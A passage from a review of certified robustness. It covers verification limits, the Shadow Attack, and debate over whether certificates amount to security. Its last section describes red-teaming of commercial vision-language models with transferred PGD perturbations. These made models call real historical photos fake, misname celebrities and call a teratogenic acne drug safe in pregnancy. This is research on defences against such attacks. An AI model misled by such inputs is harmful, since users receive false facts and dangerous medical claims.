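An attacker can cause more of these rejections. Suppose the nearest image with a different prediction is 1.5 radii from the original. The original passes the check, but if the attacker moves it one radius towards that image, the distance falls to 0.5 radii and the check fails. Every attacked version is guaranteed to pass only if the network is robust at twice the radius around the original. Mangal and colleagues mention in a footnote that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a system less useful.

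Verification speed also matters. Mangal and colleagues cite 2021 results in which a verifier needed up to five minutes per image on a small adversarially trained network. They recommend Lipschitz networks for deployment because checking robustness requires little more than computing the margin.

### Valid certificates for wrong answers

An attacker who isn't confined to the ball can obtain a valid certificate for a wrong label. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) demonstrates this with the Shadow Attack, which searches for a change that is smooth across the image, similar in all three colour channels and small on average, but larger than the certified radius at some pixels. The attack optimises the verifier's bound, not just the prediction, in favour of a wrong class, so the altered image ends up far from any decision boundary.

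They attacked eight large CROWN-IBP networks trained for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On average, the networks gave 32.7% of the attacked images a wrong label with a certificate, but only 28.8% of unaltered images a correct label with a certificate. In this test, a certificate was therefore no sign that the label was right. Every certificate was still valid, because all images within 8/255 of the altered one get the same wrong label. The claim that viewers would hardly notice the changes is less certain, because it rests on example pictures.

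Randomized smoothing had the same problem. With noise of σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was larger for attacked images (0.65) than for unaltered ones (0.47).

### Whether certification amounts to security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of prediction but does not show whether the prediction is right or whether someone has altered the input. They fear what they call security theatre, in which users read "guaranteed" as "secure" and neglect other protection.

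Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows that the prediction cannot change within some distance of an input can skip that region when searching. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) used this idea to find the smallest adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10%. They therefore want only trusted users to see certificates. This would not stop a white-box attacker, who can run the verifier without permission. The smaller changes still lie outside the certified region, so they do not contradict any certificate.

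Software bugs are a more direct danger than the rounding errors described earlier. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports a bug that made a published certifier compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small. The certifier declared 8,682 test inputs robust at a radius of 1.58, even though each had adversarial examples within that radius.

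The strongest argument for certificates is that they end the cycle of broken defences for the attacks they cover, because no later attack within the radius can overturn a correct proof. Mangal and colleagues, building on Yang and colleagues' separation argument, add that certification need not reduce accuracy in principle, though they concede that a classifier that achieves this may be hard to learn.

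The two papers seem to contradict each other. Mangal and colleagues state that an input that passes the check is not an adversarial example, while Cullen and colleagues write that a certificate does not distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones. Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker stays within the radius, and Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction cannot then be changed. They disagree about whether a real system can rely on that assumption. The Shadow Attack and the results on rotations suggest that it usually cannot, unless something else limits the attacker. The concern about security theatre has less support, because Cullen and colleagues argue partly by analogy with privacy guarantees and do not measure how users of certified networks behave.

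A certificate can rule out one kind of attack even if it does not make a system secure, but Cullen and colleagues argue that the false confidence it creates may outweigh this benefit. Mangal and colleagues admit that few practitioners use certified defences and that the practical impact of the research is unclear.

### Small changes against deployed vision-language models

Small changes matter for AI assistants that answer questions about pictures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes attacks in which a person sees an ordinary photograph while the model responds to something else. The researchers ran PGD on public CLIP models to alter a photograph so that its internal representation was close to that of a chosen text or picture. They then gave the altered photograph to commercial models whose weights they did not have.

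The researchers altered eight photographs of historical events, such as the Moon landing, by up to 8/255 to match the text "fake news", and asked six models whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of trials and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%, with the other four models in between. In a separate test, the researchers altered pictures of ten celebrities to resemble one another. Four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, and named the person the attacker had chosen in 22% to 54%.

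Attackers have reason to keep these changes small, since a visibly damaged picture would make people suspicious. Robustness at 8/255 would therefore help, but attackers can exceed that radius. Pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, were harder to disguise, so the researchers raised the limit to 32/255. At that limit, five of the six models described an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects as safe to take during pregnancy.
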